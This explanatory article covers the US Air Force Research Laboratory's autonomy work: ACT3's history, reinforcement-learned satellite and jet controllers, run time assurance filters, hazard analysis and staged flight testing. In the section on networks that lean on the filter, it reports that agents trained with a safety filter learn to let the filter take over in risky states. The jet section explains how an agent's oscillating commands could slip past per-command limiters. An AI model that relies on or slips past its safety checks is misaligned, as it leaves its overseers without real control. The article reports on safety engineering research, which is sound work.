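# The US Air Force Research Laboratory's work on autonomy and AI, including ACT3

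## What AFRL and ACT3 are, and why learned controllers are hard to trust

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) is the main research and development center of the US Department of the Air Force, which comprises the Air Force and the Space Force. It is headquartered at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio and works at more than 40 sites on subjects ranging from materials and rocket engines to lasers and pilot training. Its in-house AI group, Autonomy Capability Team 3 (ACT3), develops machine learning for aircraft and spacecraft. Much of that work concerns autonomous systems, which pursue goals without external control, within limits of authority that people have set. A satellite that chooses its own maneuvers within such limits is autonomous, unlike a merely automated one, which follows a stored list of commands.

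Several parts of the lab do research on autonomy. ACT3 began in the Sensors Directorate, whose work included recognizing targets and merging data from many sensors. The Space Vehicles Directorate, in New Mexico, worked on satellites. The 711th Human Performance Wing studies the people who operate the machines, and AFRL (2026) listed human-machine interaction and distributed teaming among the research areas of one of its divisions.

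AFRL has since dropped two of those names. In April 2026 AFRL (2026) announced its largest reorganization in nearly 30 years, which put Sensors into a new Information and Spectrum Warfare Directorate and Space Vehicles into a Space Warfare Directorate. The 711th kept its name, but its human effectiveness projects moved to a new Foundational Technology Directorate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL Restructures amid Pentagon’s Innovation Reform Effort*. Papers from before the change use the old names. Edwards (2026) reported in *Brig. Gen. Douglas Wickert Takes Helm of AFRL* that Wickert, a graduate of the Navy's test pilot school, took command of the lab in June.

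### How ACT3 came about

ACT3 grew out of a report on autonomous machines. In 2015 the Air Force's chief scientist, Greg Zacharias, wanted a companion to an earlier volume on how people and such machines work together. He asked Steven Rogers, a specialist in target recognition who had co-founded a company that uses AI to detect breast cancer, to help write it. The result was the roughly 400-page *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, 2019). According to Heck, in *AFRL senior autonomy scientist receives presidential civilian award*, the volume proposed a team that would apply AI to Air Force problems, and the 3 in the team's name refers to the third act of a play, which resolves the conflict.

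Rogers briefed the secretary of the Air Force and the chief of staff before the volume came out, and in 2018 both signed an endorsement of the model. Its first rule was to build a strong government team instead of contracting the research out. It also recommended starting with pilot projects, teaching the workforce what AI is, following a strategy, and maintaining communication across the organization, which was advice any large company might have been given at the time. Rogers then established the team and led it.

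AFRL says its commander commissioned ACT3, which it calls an "AI Special Operations organization". The phrase refers to a small group of experts working outside the usual chain of command, on what AFRL calls a start-up business model. Aviation Week's *AFRL Opens New Office To Focus On AI-Piloted Aircraft Problems* repeated the phrase but described the team's job more narrowly, as speeding up the development of combat aircraft with AI pilots.

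AFRL's account gives no exact founding date for ACT3, but a 2019 AFRL fact sheet, *Artificial Intelligence*, places the team in the Sensors Directorate. After the 2026 redesign, AFRL's *Mission Organizations* still lists ACT3 in a group of smaller organizations, but doesn't name a parent directorate. ACT3 could still belong to a larger organization, since the same group includes AFWERX, an innovation office that is part of the new Technology Transition Office.

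AFRL's public description of ACT3 also omits a current director, a headcount and a budget. An undated speaker biography, Potomac Officers Club's *Dr. Steven Rogers*, lists Rogers as leader, and AFRL's *ACT3 QuEST Talks* lists Michael Mendenhall as chief technology officer and Gilbert Peterson as chief scientist. Heck credits the 2019 report with reshaping more than $1 billion of investment between fiscal years 2018 and 2022, but that was Air Force money, not ACT3's budget.

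### What ACT3 claims and what it has released

The product ACT3 describes most fully is the Air and Space Force Cognitive Engine (ASCE), a suite of software for building AI tools. Users can start work on a laptop and move it to a cluster, with graphics processors for training and a shared system for finding and packaging data. AFRL wants to put AI "in the hands of every Airman" and says that civilian hiring, predictive maintenance, aircraft damage inspection and automated air combat may benefit. It gives no user numbers or test results in its description.

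Instead, it comes with endorsements from famous computer scientists, including Yann LeCun and Marvin Minsky, who praise the architecture but report no measurements. Minsky died in January 2016, months after Zacharias asked for the second volume, so his praise cannot be based on anything ACT3 has built since. It is also unclear how open ASCE is. The 2019 fact sheet called it open source, while AFRL now describes it as "license free", which implies no fee but doesn't guarantee that outsiders can read the code.

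The team's public code consists mostly of tools for training controllers in simulation and keeping them within limits. This work is narrower than AI at scale for two armed services, and much easier for outsiders to check. AFRL's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Autonomy Capability Team 3*, lists 15 public repositories. They include simulators for safe autonomy research, a library for run time assurance (software that monitors a controller and changes or replaces its unsafe commands) and a training library, CoRL. According to AFRL's *CoRL*, the library lets researchers move a learning system from one simulator to another without rebuilding everything around it, and AFRL cleared three public releases between 2022 and 2024.

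Contractors do part of the work, despite the model's first rule. The largest known arrangement nearby is Soaring Otter, a five-year agreement from 2021 under which the University of Dayton Research Institute helps AFRL move autonomy technology from the lab to the field. University of Dayton's *Advancing Autonomy* (2021) put its value at $88 million, and Government Technology gave the exact sum, $87,986,952, and an expected end date of February 12, 2027. AFRL committed only about $1.8 million at the start, roughly 2 percent, so the full sum is the size of the contract, not the amount AFRL has spent.

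It is unclear what the money was meant to produce. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL Wants to Capture College Creativity in Maturing AI for Autonomous Systems*, Kelly Miller of the Sensors Directorate spoke of a "unique fresh look" at complex problems, but named no concrete outcome or program that would benefit. The institute has a space autonomy team that mainly supports ACT3, but there is no public information on whether Soaring Otter funds it.

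AFRL's best-known experiment with generative AI came from another part of the lab, the Information Directorate in Rome, New York. The directorate developed the software platform behind NIPRGPT, a chatbot for unclassified work that the Air Force launched in June 2024, according to AFRL's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*. Some 700,000 people across the Defense Department used it, but the Army blocked it over security and data concerns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Air Force set the chatbot's shutdown for December 31, 2025, three weeks after the Pentagon launched its own replacement, GenAI.mil, according to the same article.

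### How a controller learns

ACT3's work on vehicles relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as a loop. A neural network receives an observation of the vehicle's state, such as where it is pointing and how fast it is turning, and outputs an action. A simulator computes the next state, and a reward function scores it. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands to millions of simulations.

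Training usually seeks the network that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one time step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Everything the designers want has to be expressed through r. If they want the satellite to avoid collisions, they can subtract a large number of points for each one, but this discourages collisions without forbidding them. A network that occasionally causes a collision can still score well on average.

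Once training ends, engineers normally freeze the network. The resulting neural network controller turns readings of the vehicle's state into commands but no longer learns. These controllers are small enough to run easily on a spacecraft's modest computer. Hobbs and colleagues give a usual range of two to six hidden layers with 32 to 512 nodes each, which comes to very roughly a million adjustable numbers at the top end. The controllers are also usually deterministic, meaning the same observation always yields the same action, so randomness is not what makes them hard to trust.

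Much of the difficulty in trusting learned controllers comes from the simulator. A controller that has only flown in simulation has adapted to the simulator's physics, including whatever the simulator leaves out. Real sensors are noisy, real thrusters and reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn a satellite) have limits, and real vehicles move in ways that no one modeled. Engineers call the move from simulation to real hardware simulation-to-reality transfer. More detailed simulators narrow the gap but run more slowly, and both training and testing need a great many runs. AFRL reported that a speaker at a 2022 summit on autonomy said testers need tens of thousands of simulation runs for every flight, and that demand for simulation exceeds supply. A common compromise is to train the controller on textbook physics first, then refine it on a better model. With a robot on the ground, engineers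 can also let the transfer fail, see what the simulator lacked and train again, but they have far less room to do this in orbit.

How much a human supervisor can help depends on which decisions the network makes. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop supervises without approving each one and can override the system. Spacecraft control has layers. People or software choose the mission's tasks, a planner turns them into a path, and a low-level controller turns the path into thrust or wheel speeds. An officer can accept or reject a battle plan drafted by software, and AFRL studies this task in its DASH experiments. But nobody can usefully approve wheel commands one at a time, so a person supervising a low-level controller can at most be on the loop, and has to notice trouble early enough for an override to matter.

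### Why the usual checks fall short

Aerospace engineers have long practiced verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. For spacecraft, according to Hobbs and colleagues, the practice developed around deterministic, rule-based software and focuses on whether code runs correctly on the flight hardware. Testers often feed the software recorded data and examine the output.

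When a controller is tested on recorded data, its commands don't change what it observes next. Suppose it turns a satellite slightly too far. In flight, the next observation would reflect the error, and the controller's response would either settle the satellite or make it swing further. In a replay, the next observation is whatever the file contains. The controller can pass every replay test and still be unstable in flight, because this instability arises only when its commands affect its later inputs. Timing and the programs that carry messages between the controller and the hardware also matter.

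Rule-based software can also fail this way, but an engineer can read a rule, see which requirement it serves and work out where it will switch from one behavior to another. Engineers can't read a network's weights like this, and good behavior at two tested points is weak evidence about the points between them. Exhaustive testing is also impractical. A satellite's rotation takes six numbers to describe, three for orientation and three for turning rates. Testing 100 values of each would require a trillion starting points, even without accounting for sensor noise or a worn-out wheel.

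Where it works, formal verification is better than testing because it proves mathematically that no state in a given range, tested or not, leads to a forbidden one. Hobbs and colleagues judged in 2026 that, for neural networks, these methods still handle only small state spaces and short stretches of time, which makes them impractical for complex spacecraft control. That could change if the tools improve.

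### The trust gap

Hobbs and colleagues call the resulting deadlock a "trust gap". People don't trust autonomous systems that have had so little testing, and without that trust they won't test them much. Hobbs and colleagues trace the idea to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), the work of a group from the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. Kerianne Hobbs led safe autonomy research at AFRL and has since moved to the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on space.

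The deadlock is worse in space than on the ground. No laboratory can fully reproduce the conditions of orbit, including its radiation and weightlessness, and tests in orbit are expensive. A mistake can also hurt people who had no part in the test, since debris from one collision can cause others. Few operators will risk losing a working satellite to gather data on a controller.

The 2022 paper separates trust from trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is how competent the system is, given the authority it holds and the harm it could do. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on it. People often use automation where it does not work because they trust it too much, or switch off automation that works because they trust it too little. Users tend to assume at first that automation is perfect and then lose faith quickly. One pilot in a study that the paper cites thought a single mistake would probably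 lead pilots to turn a system off. Overloaded operators are likely to rely on an automated aid even when they do not trust it, so heavy use of a system is poor evidence of trust. Designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand.

By that standard, "trust gap" is a slightly loaded name. It comes from people who want these systems to fly, and it makes operators' reluctance sound like the obstacle. But operators are well calibrated when they hesitate to hand a satellite to a controller with no flight record, because the evidence is missing. The deadlock also skews the evidence that does arrive. Early orbital experiments with learned controllers have mostly concerned attitude control, turning a spacecraft without changing its path. Hobbs and colleagues suggest this is because attitude control is simpler to learn and safer to test,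 since a bad turn may interrupt power or communications for a while but does not steer the satellite into another one. The flight record therefore grows fastest where failure does the least harm, and it provides much less evidence about close maneuvers around other spacecraft, where operators have the most reason to hesitate.

More simulation alone will not make operators trust a learned controller enough to fly it, because the simulator is also in doubt. Run time assurance is appealing because it can make a flight test less dangerous, so that an operator can agree to the test before trusting the controller. AFRL's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space program (STARS) paired run time assurance with neural networks that steer satellites.

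## A safety filter around a neural network that steers satellites

Fighter jets already use run time assurance. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which AFRL developed with Lockheed Martin and NASA, takes over a jet that is about to hit the ground. In this case the controller is a human pilot, who may have passed out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. The Air Force has used Auto GCAS on F-16s since 2014.

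The system predicts a collision from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the ground is clear, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The pilot can override the maneuver. One design requirement, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, was that the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that repeatedly pulled them up would be of little use to them.

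In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Its record in service is less clear. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s while announcing that Israel's F-16s would get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). But The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) had already reported 12 F-16s saved in April 2022, so either the system has saved no F-16s since or nobody has updated the figure.

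The count also leaves out the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center credits Auto GCAS with three F-22 saves between 2016 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin considers only one definite, according to The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022). Adding all three would bring the total to 16 pilots. Some disagreement is unavoidable because calling an incident a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered without the system.

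Auto GCAS guards against one danger with one maneuver. A satellite working close to another has to avoid a collision while keeping its battery charged and its sensors pointed away from the sun, and no single escape maneuver can do all three. STARS tried to meet these demands together by putting a safety filter around a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret.

### What STARS trained

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, January 2025) reported the results of STARS, a three-year program. The program's main task was inspection, in which one or more small satellites, called deputies, fly around another, called the chief, until they have seen as much of its surface as they can in sunlight. A neural network controller chooses each deputy's thrust or rotation. The mission was hypothetical, and the team tested it in simulation and in laboratories,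 not in orbit.

The networks learned to inspect most of the chief even with limited sensors. Extra sensors mainly helped them learn faster and use less fuel. Inspection, which needs only occasional adjustments, went better when the network chose from a few fixed thrust levels, while docking, which needs constant fine corrections, went better with a continuous range.

Avoiding collisions was harder to learn. In one simulation, three deputies moved among 20 inspection points. If two waypoints were less than 250 meters apart and another deputy was likely to cross the path, a collision was "effectively guaranteed". Training with rewards alone had not produced a controller safe enough to fly near a satellite.

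Satellites already have a crude form of run time assurance called safe mode. After a fault, the satellite turns its solar panels to the sun and tries to contact the ground station. This protects the satellite but interrupts the mission. The STARS team wanted a filter that would correct a bad command and let the inspection continue.

### The safe set and two kinds of filter

Engineers first define what counts as safe by writing each rule as a function hᵢ(x) of the vehicle's state x. The function is zero or positive when the vehicle obeys the rule. The safe set contains all states where hᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every rule.

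Hobbs and colleagues count 14 constraints in the introduction to their STARS paper, but their list has 11. One requires a deputy to slow down as it nears the chief. Another requires that if the deputy loses power, it can drift for an extended period without hitting the chief. A third keeps sensitive instruments from pointing at the sun, and a fourth makes the deputy hold an attitude in which it can generate enough power.

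A vehicle can obey every rule now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the example of a jet that is still at the minimum safe distance from its leader but is closing too fast to stop in time. Engineers therefore have to shrink the set of allowed states until every state in it has an available command that keeps the vehicle within the set.

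A switching filter predicts where the controller's command would take the vehicle. If the path stays in the safe set, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, it switches to a backup controller that engineers have already verified. Auto GCAS works broadly like this, with the pull-up as its backup.

An optimizing filter instead looks for the smallest correction that will do. Let u₀ be the command the network wants and u the command the vehicle receives. At each step the filter solves this problem:

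minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣᵢ(x, u) + α(hᵢ(x)) ≥ 0 for every i

Here ḣᵢ is the rate at which hᵢ would change under the command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality, called a barrier constraint, lets hᵢ fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set but prevents it from falling at the edge, where hᵢ is zero.

The filter solves for all the barrier constraints at once, so it doesn't need a separate reaction to each danger. STARS used it for most of its constraints and kept a switching filter for those that don't fit the barrier mathematics, such as a cap on total fuel use.

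### A worked example

A made-up case in one dimension shows how the optimizing filter behaves. Ignore orbital effects, and suppose that a craft is d meters from its target and closing at v meters per second. It has to slow down as it approaches, according to this rule:

h = 0.2 + 0.002d − v ≥ 0

The speed limit is then 0.4 m/s at 100 meters and 0.2 m/s at contact. Let u be the craft's acceleration toward the target. Since d falls by v meters every second, h changes at the rate −0.002v − u. With α(h) = 0.1h, the barrier constraint becomes:

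u ≤ 0.1h − 0.002v

At d = 100 m and v = 0.35 m/s, h is 0.05, so u may be at most 0.005 − 0.0007 = 0.0043 m/s². If the network outputs 0.05, the filter cuts the command to 0.0043, but it leaves an output of 0.002 unchanged. At v = 0.4 m/s, the craft is at its speed limit and h is zero, so u may be at most −0.0008 m/s². The craft must brake because the limit falls by 0.0008 m/s every second as the craft approaches.

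The constraint keeps the margin, h, from falling faster than 10 percent of its current value per second, so h can get close to zero but can't cross it. This guarantee holds whatever the network outputs, so the engineers can trust the limit without understanding the network.

### Whether it runs on a satellite

Spacecraft processors can be a decade or more behind those on the ground, so solving an optimization problem several times a second can strain them. The STARS team ran the networks and filters on both commercial and radiation-tolerant processors. Hobbs and colleagues report that the networks and most filter configurations had a maximum observed run time well below 2 milliseconds. The inspection system needs at most ten commands a second, or one every 100 milliseconds, so those run times are easily short enough.

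The reported results don't cover radiation-hardened processors, which survive best in space and are usually the slowest. The filter also takes longer when it has to correct the network's commands than when they are already safe. The tests provide only the longest observed time, but a designer would want a proven worst case for when the network is behaving badly.

### Networks that lean on the filter

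The filter works with any controller in flight, but using it during training changes what the controller learns. To find out how, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). An ablation study removes or changes one component at a time to see what each contributes. This one compared four kinds of filter, several ways of including them in training and two learning algorithms, with 10 random seeds each. The team then tested every trained agent with and without the filter.

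The study concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. If the filter always steps in before a crash, the agent never experiences the crash and has no incentive to avoid the states that lead to it. In the STARS paper, Hobbs and colleagues describe agents that let the filter take over in riskier states instead of behaving safely themselves, unless the reward function discourages this, for example by penalizing each intervention.

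An agent that depends on the filter may be safe while the filter works, but it is riskier than an independent one if the filter fails or if an operator switches off a constraint, as the STARS interface allows. The filter also has to correct it more often, which takes more computing time. Penalizing interventions seems like an easy precaution, though engineers still need to test the agent without its filter to see whether the penalty worked.

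### Proving that the network itself is safe

The alternative is to prove properties of the network itself. STARS researchers and partners at Stanford did this for a small docking network in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal et al., 2024). They proved that the deputy would eventually dock from any starting point in a bounded region around the chief, and that it would never dock faster than a safe speed.

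A safety filter doesn't provide the first of these results. A deputy can circle the chief indefinitely on a natural elliptical path without using fuel, satisfying the collision constraint but never docking. Proofs of this kind would therefore be useful even on a satellite with a perfect filter.

But the docking problem was two-dimensional, so position and velocity took only four numbers to describe, while the model behind one of STARS's attitude filters uses 19. Hobbs and colleagues called the proof state of the art but acknowledged that the method was limited to the inputs and outputs of small networks and to fairly simple motion. Such proofs still can't handle complex spacecraft control, so for now safety depends mostly on the filter.

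### Which dangers make it into the constraints

The guarantee covers only the specified constraints. In the worked example, the rule lets the craft touch any part of its target at 0.2 m/s, which might be fine at a docking port but very bad at a solar panel.

Hazard analysis is the main way to find such gaps before flight. Hobbs and colleagues' 2022 analysis covered a hypothetical jet test called Have Leash, not the STARS satellites. In the test, a neural network would fly a jet into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human, while an optimizing filter would prevent collisions and keep the jet inside the test range. A safety pilot on board could take control at any time.

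The analysis starts with unacceptable losses, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft. Analysts work back to the hazards that could cause those losses and write a constraint against each hazard. They then examine the commands and feedback that pass between people and machines. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous if it came in the wrong situation, came too early or too late, lasted for the wrong length of time or never came. This identifies possible accidents in which every component works as designed but the components interact badly.

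For Have Leash, the team identified six hazards. The filter's two functions deal with flying too close to the other aircraft and leaving the permitted airspace. A separate monitor deals with loss of control and overly violent maneuvers by handing the jet to the safety pilot when quantities such as its roll rate exceed set limits. The other two hazards are losing the test data and failing to carry out the planned operations.

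Some dangers are also hard to write as firm rules. Crossing the leader's jet wash quickly may be harmless, but lingering in it can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. The team made avoiding the wash a soft constraint. It shapes the network's training, but the filter does not enforce it.

A list of hazards and constraints is also the natural starting point for an airworthiness argument. MIL-HDBK-516C is the Defense Department's handbook of criteria for certifying that military aircraft are safe to fly. Without a filter, engineers would have to show that the network never sends a dangerous command. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

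With a filter, engineers can argue that no dangerous command reaches the controls. They need evidence that the constraints cover the hazards and that the filter enforces them on time, uses good data and cannot be bypassed. This is still demanding, but it is much more manageable because the filter is ordinary software that an engineer can read. The Have Leash analysis covers only a proof-of-concept flight, which needs less evidence than an operational aircraft. The handbook applies to aircraft, so a satellite operator would need to make the case under other rules.

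### When the model or the measurements are wrong

Even with a complete list of constraints, a filter protects a vehicle only if it has a sound model of how the vehicle moves and a good estimate of the vehicle's state. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) tested a STARS attitude filter under favorable conditions. Measurements were exact, nothing disturbed the satellite, and no other controller was pushing it toward danger. All 5,000 simulated runs began inside the safe set, with a 5 percent buffer.

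The filter succeeded in 98.32 percent of the runs and failed in the other 84. In about half of the failures, a sensor pointed too close to the sun. Failures were more common when certain reaction wheels started near their speed limits, probably because those wheels had little capacity left to turn the satellite. The starting states satisfied every written constraint, but some may have made a later violation unavoidable.

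Constraints can also conflict. When the filter could not satisfy all of them, the team let it break the communication constraint, under a large mathematical penalty, and did not count these breaches as failures. If the filter still found no solution, the simulation passed the original command through unchanged. That is acceptable in a simulation, but in flight it would bypass the filter, which an airworthiness argument has to rule out.

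The model left out Earth's shadow, which satellites in low orbit regularly pass through. A filter that relies on this model could treat the battery as safe just before the solar panels stop producing power.

Bad measurements cause similar problems. Suppose the craft in the worked example is 100 meters from its target, but its sensor reads 150. At 0.35 m/s, even with no error in its own calculations, the filter would get an h of 0.15 instead of 0.05 and allow an acceleration of 0.0143 m/s², more than three times the correct limit.

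This dependence on data has delayed a real system. AFRL extended Auto GCAS to prevent midair collisions as well, and successfully flight-tested the combined system in 2017. Years later, AFRL said the system was ready for transition except that it lacked a fast, encrypted data link suitable for operations. The system needs that link to receive the positions of other aircraft.

The STARS team builds some of the uncertainty into the filter. One method assumes that unmodeled disturbances stay within a known bound and keeps the vehicle safe against the worst of them. In the worked example, if an unknown force might add as much as 0.001 m/s² of acceleration toward the target, the filter can subtract that from the limit and allow 0.0033 m/s² instead of 0.0043. Another method limits how fast a satellite rotates even when faults abruptly change its state.

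Some evidence also comes from physical tests. At Georgia Tech, a person with a joystick acted as the untrusted controller of a satellite test platform, and the filter kept the platform's sensor out of a forbidden cone. AFRL used drones in place of satellites, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the network and filter still performed the task and met the constraints with real measurements instead of simulated ones.

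These replies are good, but the guarantee then holds only if the disturbance stays within the bound. If the real disturbance is 0.002 m/s², a filter that allows for 0.001 can let the craft break its speed limit. A very large bound is safer, but it makes the craft slow or leaves the filter with no acceptable command. Sensor error needs separate treatment, which McQuinn and colleagues left to future work. To choose sensible bounds, engineers have to test real hardware and measure its errors.

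## Testing AI in stages, in orbit and in jets

Engineers can measure those errors by adding real hardware to their tests one piece at a time. Hobbs and colleagues did this in their 2026 framework paper, which follows a neural network from a textbook simulation into orbit on a six-unit CubeSat, a small satellite built in units of 10-centimeter cubes. Most of the authors work at the Aerospace Corporation, and the others are from AFRL, Texas A&M University and the University of Dayton Research Institute. The experiment adapted AFRL's STARS research.

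The satellite had to aim a sensor fixed to its body within 30 degrees of a target direction, while keeping the sensor pointed at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Thirty degrees is a loose requirement, about the width of three fists side by side at arm's length. The task was hard because the Sun moved relative to the target, so the two requirements could conflict.

The network chose attitude waypoints, the orientations the satellite should turn to next, and the attitude control system drove the reaction wheels to make the turns. The University of Würzburg had already given a network more direct control in orbit, letting it command a satellite's wheels and magnetic coils.

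### What each stage can reveal

The team began with thousands of simulations based on textbook physics. These need so little computing that engineers can look for failures, for example by using an algorithm to search for the starting conditions that cause the most trouble. The team then moved to a more detailed model of the actual test satellite, the kind that begins to show effects such as wheels reaching their limits.

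The network then went through ten processor-in-the-loop tests, in which it ran on the spacecraft's processor and steered a simulated satellite. These tests revealed that the software calculated waypoints incorrectly and that it issued commands too often, before the satellite had settled from the previous turn. Replaying recorded data would probably not have revealed the second problem.

The team then ran eight hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real components exchange signals with a simulated vehicle. A twin of the satellite's attitude control board received the commands and drove reaction wheels. Such tests can reveal faulty connections between components, but the team did not deliberately break anything or measure the force the wheels produced, so a wheel that spun at the right speed but delivered too little torque could have gone unnoticed. Hobbs and colleagues do not name any fault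 that surfaced only at this stage, and they now recommend reserving such tests for high-risk scenarios and final designs.

The researchers skipped one stage of their framework, robotic emulation, because the experiment involved no cameras or other new sensing. In emulation, drones or robotic arms act out a satellite's motion at a reduced scale. If one meter in the laboratory stands for 1,000 meters in space, a one-centimeter wobble becomes a 10-meter error, a harsh test for a controller meant to fly one satellite near another.

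### What happened in orbit

In orbit, the satellite kept its sensor more than 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun approached the target direction, the network turned the sensor away, and at about 1,250 seconds the satellite stopped meeting its 30-degree pointing requirement. Hobbs and colleagues count this as correct behavior because avoiding the Sun mattered more.

That is fair if the conflict was unavoidable. When the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target, no controller can meet both requirements, because every orientation within 30 degrees of the target is also within 45 degrees of the Sun. When the Sun is farther away, a better choice of waypoints might have met both.

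The team also tested an AI watchdog, software that monitors a controller and raises an alert when it predicts poor performance. Unlike a safety filter, it does not change commands. This watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model of the network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce a command. The team fitted it to simulation data to estimate the probability of meeting both requirements from those numbers. It also produces an outlier score, which rises when the situation looks unlike the simulations.

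On the flight data, BetterNet's predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. The outlier score stayed low. Six minutes' warning could be very useful to a human on the loop, as long as the satellite was in contact with the ground.

But the Sun's path is predictable, so a short geometric calculation before the flight could have revealed the approaching conflict without examining the network. A watchdog would be more valuable if it could warn of problems that nobody can calculate in advance, such as a wheel wearing out. One successful warning also isn't enough to estimate the false alarm rate, which matters because operators soon learn to ignore a watchdog that raises an alarm on every orbit.

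### How far one flight goes

The simulations matched the flight well. The error in the satellite's orientation was typically under 5 degrees and was largest as the satellite settled after big turns. However, the team ran these comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's true starting conditions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that nobody can know the starting state precisely enough days or weeks ahead. They consider tests before a flight useful mainly for showing trends and expected bounds.

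The comparison is good evidence that the simulators model the satellite's motion accurately, but weaker evidence for the conclusion that ground testing "can accurately predict on-orbit behavior". Publishing the expected bounds before a flight, then checking whether the satellite stays within them, would be a stronger test. The published results also cover only one pointing scenario with a healthy satellite, so they provide little evidence of how the network handles faults.

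The most important missing result is the safety filter's performance, which Hobbs and colleagues considered too extensive to include and left for future work. Without that result, readers can't tell whether the network avoided the Sun unaided or the filter had to correct it. That matters because Hamilton and colleagues had found that networks trained with a filter can come to depend on it. Filters that work on waypoints also have less control than the ones in the STARS simulations. They can adjust the network's waypoints or switch to another controller, but they cannot directly limit torque or turning rate.

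All of this testing applies to a frozen network. If engineers retrain it on the ground with new flight data, they can repeat the stages before uploading the new version. A network that learned in orbit would leave engineers much less time for testing, and Hobbs and colleagues expect its safety to depend heavily on watchdogs and filters.

### From simulation to an uncrewed jet

AFRL had already used a similar approach with jets. Its Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) team used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to fly and fight. The work built on Skyborg, a program unveiled in 2019 to develop software that could fly several types of drone. Skyborg's software had flown two other drones by 2023, according to TWZ's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat ‘Challenge Problem’ While Under AI Control*, so AACO was not the first to fly a drone with AI.

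The first real aircraft AACO used was the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School and can imitate other aircraft. Human pilots on board can take over. In December 2022, AFRL and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) shared 12 flight tests in which AI agents (trained programs) flew the jet. AFRL's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program flew dogfights against simulated AI opponents.

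Engineers could swap one program's agents for the other's in minutes. An AACO official said the jet's safety trip system let the team change an agent after a flight and fly again within hours, without airworthiness problems. If the safety case had depended on the network rather than on a separate mechanism, each new version of the network would have needed a new safety case.

AFRL's agents next flew an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie made by Kratos, during a three-hour flight from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida on July 25, 2023. According to AFRL (2023), the algorithms had already been through millions of hours of simulation, 10 flights on the X-62A, hardware-in-the-loop tests with the XQ-58A and ground tests.

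It is unclear how demanding the flight was. AFRL's announcement described an agent solving a "tactically relevant" problem in the air, but TWZ noted that the Air Force gave no details of the tasks. King's *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* described the July flight more modestly, as a demonstration of standard aviation tasks, navigation and safety guardrails. The air combat came on August 22, with simulated opponents and weapons. The 40th Flight Test Squadron carried out that flight with support from AFRL and Kratos.

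### What the safety framework contained

Col. Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said the July 2023 flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". AFRL's announcement did not list the layers. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (2024), Ryan Bowers, the lead test engineer, and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described what is almost certainly the same framework and divided it into three parts.

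Command limiters in the aircraft kept the agent's commands for roll rate, throttle and g-load (the force of a turn or pull-up) within a permitted range. If the jet went beyond its speed or altitude limits, its computer disabled the agent, leveled the aircraft and returned control to a remote pilot.

The second part was the agent itself. Its developers had trained it in simulation to stay within the limits, and it was supposed to disable itself if it exceeded them. The third part was the test team, whose members learned beforehand what unsafe behavior might look like. The remote pilot could switch the agent off at any time and had to do so if the jet broke a limit.

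This is much simpler than the optimizing filter in STARS. The limiters checked the size of each command separately, not the commands' combined effect or their effect over time. Suppose the permitted roll rate is 60 degrees per second in either direction. An agent could roll the jet left at 20, right at 40 and left again at 60, swinging more violently each time, and every command would pass.

Bowers and Thomas found this weakness before the flight, using the same kind of hazard analysis AFRL had applied to Have Leash. They treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the rest of the system could handle whatever it did. They also found that the team could not easily change the speed and altitude limits that triggered the agent's cutoff. Testing the cutoff would therefore have meant flying the jet to its real limits, where a failed cutoff is most dangerous.

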